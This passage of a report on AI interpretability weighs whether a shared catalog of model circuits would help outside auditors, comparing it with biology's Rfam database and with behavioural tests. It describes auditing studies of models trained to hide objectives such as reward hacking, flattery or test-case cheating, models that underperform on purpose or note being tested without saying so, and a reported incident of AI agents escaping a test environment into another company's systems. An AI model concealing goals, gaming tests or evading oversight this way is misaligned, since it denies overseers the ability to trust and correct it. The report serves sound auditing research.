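These tests might have been unable to detect a difference. To rule this out, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue meant the model should copy a word from the prompt, and another meant it should ignore the prompt and use a memorized table. In six models, ablations confirmed that the rules depended on different components. The same tests detected the difference clearly, with an average transfer efficiency of −6 percent. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79, compared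 with 0.21 for circuits for different rules.

A smaller experiment on choosing between "is" and "are" gave similar results to the copying task, with transfer efficiencies between 94 and 99 percent.

### Overlap or transfer

The results of Rai and colleagues are compatible with those of Makou and colleagues because the two groups varied different things in their prompts. Adding a third person to the sentence or changing the position in the list can change the steps needed to find the answer, while replacing common words with rare ones doesn't change the steps for copying a word. Neither result can be assumed to hold for a new set of prompts without testing.

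Overlap alone is a poor test of whether circuits are interchangeable. The circuits that failed to transfer in both directions had a median overlap of 0.45, higher than the 0.37 for the interchangeable circuits in the largest Pythia model. This comparison is rough because the search methods differ. But even within the study by Rai and colleagues, overlap was about the same for pairs that transferred in both directions (0.54) and pairs that transferred in one (0.55).

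Transfer tests are more informative, though they have limits too. Rai and colleagues estimated noise by resampling their test data, which doesn't capture differences between repeated searches. Some of the smaller failures could therefore come from a search that happened to omit a useful connection. Such an omission is unlikely to explain the drop from 0.93 to 0.27 on the box task, given how well repeated circuits transferred in Pythia. The Pythia tests treated each connection the same at every word position, so they could have missed differences in where the model uses it.

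The result of a transfer test also depends on which connections stay active. Many studies keep all outgoing connections from the selected components, including those outside the circuit. When Makou and colleagues tested the core common to all five conditions this way, its accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher than when they kept only the listed connections. If a catalog entry claims that particular connections matter, researchers need to use the stricter test.

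The same component can work differently on different prompts. According to Makou and colleagues, Franco and colleagues found in 2026 that a name mover head can play the same role but carry different internal signals for different sentence templates. A catalog entry for the name circuit might therefore be right about each head's role but wrong about the features behind that role.

### Whether a circuit explanation is unique

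Repeating a search and improving the tests can reduce disagreement between circuits, but there may be no single correct circuit to find. Méloux and colleagues studied this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. According to Makou and colleagues' summary, one network could contain several circuits that reproduced its behavior without error, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the network's internal causes and effects. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size.

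One circuit can have two interpretations. Network A, from the beginning of this report, detects when exactly one of two switches is on. In the earlier description, neuron p counts the switches that are on and neuron q corrects the total. In another, p detects whether at least one switch is on, and q cancels the output if both are. Both descriptions are correct for every possible input.

Large models may have the same problem. Chen and colleagues reported in 2026 that circuits with little overlap can support the same task in language models. Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons for such results:

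- The search is unstable and gives different answers when repeated.
- Several small sets of connections reproduce the behavior equally well.
- The model itself contains independent routes to the answer.

Their evidence supports the first two explanations but can't confirm the third. GPT-2's backup name movers are closer to an independent route because they take over when the usual heads are missing, but they still rely on earlier parts of the same circuit.

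### Where the comparison with gene circuits fails

In biology, Payne and Wagner enumerated small gene circuits and found that one wiring pattern can have many functions and that most functions don't need a particular pattern. Similarly, a diagram that shows only which attention heads influence which doesn't determine what the heads compute, and other heads might do the same job.

A gene network's wiring diagram leaves out binding strengths, thresholds and delays, which are difficult to measure in a living cell. A neural network's weights, by contrast, are available as exact numbers. Together with the architecture and the input, they determine the output, apart from any random sampling of the next word. Researchers can therefore calculate whether something that looks like an AND or OR gate in a circuit diagram behaves like one.

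Experiments on neural networks are also more precise than experiments on cells. The lactose genes, which Alon's group used as a control for the arabinose loop, differed from it in more than one regulatory link. An interpretability researcher can remove a single connection, rerun the same prompt with everything else unchanged, and repeat this for thousands of prompts. This makes it much easier than in a cell to settle whether a particular connection matters for those prompts.

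Even exact ablation leaves the interpretation uncertain, because the result can depend on what the researcher substitutes for the missing activation. When Makou and colleagues substituted activations from altered prompts in the copying task, a band's own connections had a small but statistically significant advantage on that band. The advantage wasn't significant when they used zeros or averages. Ablation can also change how the rest of the model behaves, as with the backup name movers.

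Payne and Wagner compared separate biological circuits, each with its own rules. The remaining uncertainty in a language model is different because the competing circuits are selections from one network whose weights are all known, so more measurements won't necessarily single out one of them. A catalog could instead record the connections that recur in several searches, the known alternatives, and the prompts on which the circuit passed or failed a transfer test.

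## How a shared catalog would change an audit

Most auditors don't have time to work out a model's circuits from scratch. A catalog would help them if it saved time or revealed problems that other methods miss. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show how well auditors do without one, and how much existing interpretability tools help them.

### How audits use interpretability now

Researchers test auditing methods with games in which one group gives a model a hidden problem and others, who don't know what it is, try to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues took a model that had learned to exploit its training process for high scores (reward hacking) and trained it to conceal this objective. Three of four human teams discovered the objective. People who know the answer can't audit the same model again, so in *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart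 and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor and prepared 56 models for it to examine.

All 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or giving researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback. Sheshadri and colleagues instilled each behavior in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the model and usually has one extra tool. At the end it makes ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the run counts as a success if any is right.

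| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent only chats with the model | 35.5% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | The model continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant | 58.0% |
| User sampling with generated prompts | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | The model has to continue an answer that someone else began | 51.6% |
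| Petri transcripts | The agent reads conversations from an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | A direction for honesty is added to the model's activations | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools don't use the model's internals. They work well because a second language model writes many varied prompts for them. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, these tools did no better than chat alone.

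Tools that read or change activations gave mixed results. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned from documents and had weaker training against confession. On models with stronger training against confession, the agent's success rate was 3 to 4 percentage points lower with these tools than with chat alone.

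Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they helped with one model that opposed AI regulation. The agent found this behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, in 8 with the autoencoder, whose active features related to AI governance, and in 15 with prefilling that used generated prompts. Another model cheated on programming tasks by writing code for the specific test cases. The autoencoder showed features for the format of programming contests, and the agent then asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. A catalog entry linking those features to this way of cheating might have led the agent to test for it.

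The results may overstate how well interpretability tools would do on real problems, because narrow fine-tuning tends to change a small, easily interpreted part of a model. The benchmark also doesn't penalize wrong guesses, so it is a poor measure of false alarms, which would be a serious problem for a catalog.

Anthropic's researchers typically start with a conversation in which a model did something worrying and look for the important features in it, as Der, Kamath and Thompson explain in *Circuits Updates* (2026). If a reply has 300 tokens and 50 features are active at each token, there are 15,000 activations to interpret, and many concern grammar or word choice. Der and colleagues therefore averaged the activations over a whole reply before training the autoencoder, which would leave only 50 feature activations to interpret. A language model judged the averaged features the better description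 of the conversation 77 percent of the time. But ordinary features were better for identifying one passage among ten, with 95 percent accuracy compared with 74 percent for the averaged features.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Auditors of an updated model can also compare it with the previous version and ignore whatever stayed the same. They can do this with a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns a single set of features for two models. Ordinary crosscoders work poorly when fine-tuning has changed only a small part of the model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) changes the training to favor directions that differ between the two versions. In tests on ten models with known changes, such as invented facts or a secret word, it found directions that caused the new behavior in each case. It outperformed methods based on sparse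 autoencoders but only matched other methods.

Simpler comparisons can work too. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

Comparing unrelated models is harder. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) presents its method as a first step for discovering unexpected differences, to be followed by rigorous validation.

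These comparisons show that something has changed, but an auditor still has to find out what the new part does. If it matches a catalog entry, the entry suggests an answer. A comparison also can't reveal a problem that was already in the earlier version, but a catalog could if someone had recorded the mechanism.

### Existing collections and the example of Rfam

Neuronpedia is probably the largest public collection of interpretability results. It lets people browse features from published autoencoders, with automatically written labels and examples of text that activates them. It also hosts interactive tools, such as Ayonrinde and Lindsey's demo (2026, *Circuits Updates*) of a method for reading out the concepts in a model's intermediate layers. The labels and examples describe features in particular models, but they don't provide a rule for recognizing a circuit in another model.

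Other collections contain networks that researchers built to have known circuits. Tracr, a tool from 2023, turns a human-written program into the weights of a transformer. The 600 transformers that Sun and Toneva built for the rearrangement task serve a similar purpose. Researchers can test search methods on these networks by comparing the results with the known circuits, but an auditor can't use them to learn which circuits to expect in a commercial model.

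Biologists have a more complete example in Rfam, a database of RNA families founded in 2002. Its entries describe RNA molecules that function in the cell directly instead of encoding a protein. According to *Rfam 13.0*, many findings about these molecules would otherwise stay "locked up in figures and supplementary information files", which is also where most published circuits are.

An Rfam entry has to recognize relatives whose sequences have changed. RNA folds because certain letters pair up, G with C and A with U. Suppose position 3 pairs with position 20, and one species has G and C there while another has A and U. A letter-by-letter comparison would count two differences, although both pairs can hold the molecule in the same shape. Rfam therefore uses a covariance model, which takes account of the pairs as well as the single letters. It gives a new sequence the score

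log₂ (probability of the sequence in this family / probability of the sequence by chance).

A sequence with a score of 30 is about a billion times as likely under the family's model as under the chance model. Circuits need a similar rule, because their parts also vary while the relations between them stay the same. For instance, networks that do modular addition use different frequencies in the same formula, and in Pythia different heads take over the same role.

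The table pairs each main part of an Rfam entry, as Ontiveros-Palacios, Cooke and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Rfam 15*, with a possible equivalent for circuits.

| Part of an Rfam entry | Possible equivalent for circuits |
|---|---|
| Seed alignment: known examples, lined up position by position | The circuit in several models, with corresponding parts paired |
| Consensus structure: the base pairs that the examples share | The roles and connections that the examples share |
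| Covariance model, which scores any new sequence | A program that scores any subgraph of a new model |
| Gathering threshold: the lowest score that counts as a match | A threshold based on models known to have or lack the circuit |
| All matches in a standard set of genomes | Results for a standard set of models, including failures |

Published circuits usually come with one example and a description of each part's role. Most lack the last three fields, which are needed to search a new model automatically and to know how far to trust a match.

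Curators set the threshold separately for each family. According to *Rfam 12.0*, it lies between the lowest score of a presumed true relative and the highest score of a presumed unrelated sequence. Rfam doesn't accept a family if no threshold separates the two groups, and *Annotating RNA motifs in sequences and alignments* notes that this rule excludes many small RNA motifs. A circuit catalog with the same rule would have to reject the bare feedforward loop, because it appeared in all 99 of Kenney's attribution graphs.

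Rfam's curators also correct old entries. The entry for one RNA switch had the right five helices but lacked a sixth and several other contacts, which became clear from the molecule's three-dimensional structure. They have revised 65 families this way. For the 2024 release, they enlarged the set of genomes from 14,774 to 26,106 species and searched it again for every family. Twenty-three families that had no matches gained at least one, and 21 other families lost all of theirs. A circuit catalog would need the same regular retesting, probably more often, because new models appear every few weeks.

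However, an Rfam-style alignment would probably work less well for models that different companies trained from scratch than it does for RNA. The sequences in an RNA family align because they descend from a common ancestor, which these models lack.

### Probes, steering vectors and labels in a new model

A recognition rule could also use directions in the activations. A probe is a direction that detects whether a concept is present, and a steering vector is one researchers add to the activations to push the model towards a concept. If these directions transferred well between models, a catalog could store them once and users could apply them to a new model with little work.

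Probes and steering vectors often transfer between models in the same family. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear map between the activations of a smaller and a larger model. A probe transferred from the 70-million-weight Pythia model to the 160-million-weight version was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model. Transferred steering vectors that change the language of the answer worked well for some languages and poorly for others. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that steering vectors from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion weights could steer the 8-billion-weight version, with similar trends to the originals in most cases.

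Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, made the harder comparison between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models from three different companies. For two models A and B, they used neutral text to fit a map M from A's activations to B's and a separate map N in the other direction. A steering vector d from model A simply becomes Md in model B. A probe w needs the reverse map. Its score in A is w · a, where a stands for A's activations. Since a is approximately Nb plus a constant, where b stands for B's activations, the score is approximately

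w · Nb = (Nᵀw) · b,

so the probe for model B is Nᵀw.

A probe's score is the chance that it rates an example with the concept higher than one without it, where 0.5 is guessing. If model B's own probe scores 0.97 and the transferred one 0.90, the transferred probe keeps 0.40 of the 0.47 above guessing, or 85 percent. For truthfulness and sentiment, the transferred probes kept 81 to 91 percent. Transferred steering vectors kept 44 to 93 percent of their effect, less than the probes in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

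The difference between the two is only a tendency, because nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. Some of the loss in steering may also come from the maps, which fit the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than the neutral texts.

Even within one model, the best direction for detecting a concept wasn't the best for changing it. For truthfulness, the best probe shifted the model's answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as the standard steering vector did, with the same side effect on unrelated text. A catalog should therefore store detection and steering directions separately and record how well each worked in every model.

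Feature labels are harder to transfer, because each belongs to a feature in a particular autoencoder, and many features don't reappear even when researchers retrain the autoencoder on the same model. Chen and colleagues' maps can transfer a whole autoencoder from a small model to a larger one. The transferred autoencoder is better than random but clearly worse than one trained on the larger model, and features for meaning transferred differently from features for text structure. A transferred label is therefore a guess that an auditor would need to check on new text. The transferred autoencoder is still a good starting point for further training, which needed 30 to 50 percent less computation to reach high accuracy in the Pythia models.

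### An audit with a catalog

Suppose a bank has fine-tuned an open language model to recommend whether to approve loan applications. An outside auditor has the weights and two weeks. With a catalog, the audit could go as follows:

1. **Search for known circuits.** A program first checks the places where the base model is known to have them, and then looks elsewhere. Biologists' tools work in a similar order. *RNAhub* searches Rfam first, runs a statistical test on the match and lets the user decide whether to continue with a search of whole genomes.
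2. **Confirm each match by ablation.** The match passes if removing it harms the expected behavior much more than removing a random control set does, and harms unrelated behaviors much less.
3. **List what remains unexplained.** For each important behavior, the auditor runs the confirmed circuits without the rest of the model and measures how much of the behavior they reproduce.
4. **Investigate the gaps.** The auditor spends the remaining time on behaviors with no confirmed circuit and on those that the circuits only partly explain.

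In step 3, the auditor might find that circuits for looking up and comparing numbers reproduce 85 percent of the model's preference for approval or refusal when the applications contain only financial figures, but 40 percent when the applications also contain a postcode. The model may be using the postcode in a way that no catalog entry covers, and investigating this would be a good use of most of the two weeks.

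Since circuits rarely explain all of a behavior, the auditor would have to look for cases where the unexplained part is unusually large or depends on something the model shouldn't use.

### False matches and how to remove them

Suppose a catalog has 500 entries and a program tests each one on 10,000 candidate subgraphs of a model, for a total of 5 million comparisons. If only 0.1 percent of them give a false match, the search produces 5,000 false matches, an average of ten per entry. Almost every entry would seem to be present in every model, including an entry for deception in an honest model.

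Suppose the model contains 200 of the circuits and the search finds 180. The table shows how confirmation tests change the results if 90 percent of the true matches pass each test.

| Stage | True matches | False matches | Share of matches that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 180 | 5,000 | 3% |
| After a test that 5% of false matches pass | 162 | 250 | 39% |
| After a test that 1% of false matches pass | 162 | 50 | 76% |
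| After two independent tests that 1% pass | 146 | 0.5 | over 99% |

Each test also removes some true matches, so after two tests the auditor has lost 54 of the 200 circuits. A program would have to do most of the testing, because a person spending ten minutes on each of the 5,180 matches would need more than 860 hours.

The last row is correct only if the tests are independent, and they may not be. Removing parts that the model uses for many tasks harms the expected behavior whether or not the match is correct. If a tenth of the 5,000 false matches contained such parts and always passed the first 1 percent test, about 545 false matches would survive instead of 50, and only 23 percent of the remaining matches would be true. Repeating the same ablation with new prompts wouldn't help much. Step 2 of the audit therefore also measures the effect on unrelated behaviors.

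A search for circuits that a fine-tuned model has inherited would produce far fewer false matches, because their locations are already known. Testing each of the 500 entries at one location instead of 10,000 would give an average of half a false match in total, before any confirming test.

The 0.1 percent false-match rate is an assumption, and the builders of a real catalog would have to measure the rate for each entry. If a recognition rule gives no false match in 3,000 independent comparisons with models known to lack the circuit, they can be 95 percent confident that its rate is below 0.1 percent. Networks with scrambled weights would be an easy source of comparisons, but they would probably understate the rate. They contain far fewer organized circuits than trained models do, so the rule has fewer chances to mistake another circuit for the one in the entry.

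### When the search finds nothing

The opposite error is to miss a harmful mechanism because the catalog has no entry for it or the model has a version that the recognition rule doesn't cover. This could be more dangerous than a false match, which leads to further tests, because auditors who find nothing may stop investigating.

Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 models have a hidden harmful mechanism. The catalog covers 30 percent of such mechanisms, and the search finds 90 percent of the covered ones. It then detects about 14 of the 50 harmful models and misses 36. Assuming that further tests eliminate all false alarms, the search clears 986 models, 36 of which are harmful. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that a model is harmful only from 5 percent to about 3.7 percent. If the catalog covered every harmful mechanism, the chance would fall to about 0.5 percent.

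A shared catalog would probably have the poorest coverage of the mechanisms that matter most in an audit. Researchers have mainly cataloged simple behaviors that small models can perform, such as copying names or comparing years. A new form of deception in a more capable model would have no entry until someone discovered and studied it.

A public catalog could also give developers an incentive to train models until a search finds no harmful mechanism. Such training might remove the mechanism, or only change it enough for the search rule to miss it. AuditBench reports that interpretability tools that helped on some models stopped helping when models were trained more strongly not to confess, which may be a warning of this problem.

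Prepared results may also make auditors look less carefully. In AuditBench, agents that read summaries of Petri's conversations questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas taken from Petri. Agents with summaries found the models that defer too readily to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents with chat alone. But they found a hidden behavior related to animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for agents with chat alone. Human auditors may react differently, but a long list of confirmed circuits could easily have the same effect on them.

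An audit report should give the result of a search and state which circuits the auditor searched for, how often the search finds them in models known to contain them, and how much of the model's behavior remained unexplained. A report that gives only the result, such as "no harmful circuits found", is much less informative.

### Who would benefit

Outside auditors would probably benefit most from a shared catalog, because they have little time and can't rely on years of experience with one company's models. Henry's blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026) describes one outside investigation. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research then spent six days on site, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, and couldn't run the main model involved.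 A catalog would not have helped with that model, because searching for circuits requires access to the weights or at least the activations.

Demand for outside audits will grow because an Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires the largest AI developers to have annual independent audits. The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The law also sets rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of reports, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 start date left about a year and a half to develop the necessary expertise.

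But these audits may not involve circuits. They have to confirm that companies follow their own published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). An auditor would have reason to examine a model's internals if the framework relied on them, for instance if a company cited interpretability results as evidence that its model wasn't hiding abilities.

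Developers of fine-tuned models would probably also benefit. Many adapt an open model and can't afford their own circuit research. The base model's developer could publish a catalog of the model's circuits with the weights, and everyone who adapted the model could check which circuits still worked. The companies that train the most advanced models have less to gain, because they have their own interpretability teams and their newest models are the most likely to contain mechanisms that nobody has cataloged.

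### The case for behavioral tests and per-model tools

A catalog would take years of skilled work, and auditors might get more from putting that work into other methods. In AuditBench, the best tools only prompted the model in unusual ways. Such tests don't require any knowledge of circuits and work on a new architecture immediately. They also measure what the model does, which is what users and regulators mostly care about.

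Behavioral tests have limits too. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game in which auditors without access to a model's internals couldn't identify models that deliberately underperformed. Models also increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than a predecessor's. If this continues, a model's outputs will reveal less about why it acted, and auditors will need to look inside it more often.

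Instead of a catalog, auditors could use a tool trained on the model they're auditing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model's activations reflected a belief that it was being tested, but its output didn't mention it. On an automated auditing benchmark, agents with these descriptions outperformed agents with other tools.

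With this method, an auditor doesn't need to know in advance which circuits to look for, so entries missing from a catalog aren't a problem. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful explanation, and a description can sound plausible but be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods. A catalog of tested circuits could provide one such check, but only for the mechanisms it covers.

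The teams best placed to build a catalog have changed direction. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully through their parts and how those parts interact. Over the past year the team has moved towards work that should help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehavior that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of specific incidents. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, described a similar change at Google DeepMind in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). One of Nanda's reasons was that simple steering had worked better than more complex methods in research on Claude Sonnet's awareness of being tested.

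These decisions make it less likely that Anthropic or Google DeepMind will write the first few hundred entries. They don't show that a catalog would fail, since a team can give up a project that is possible but slow.

AuditBench could help decide whether a catalog is worth the effort. Researchers could give one group of agents a catalog and another group the same amount of extra computing time for behavioral tests. The catalog should cover only half of the hidden behaviors. The comparison would show how much the catalog helps with the behaviors it covers, and whether agents who find nothing in it give up too early on the rest.
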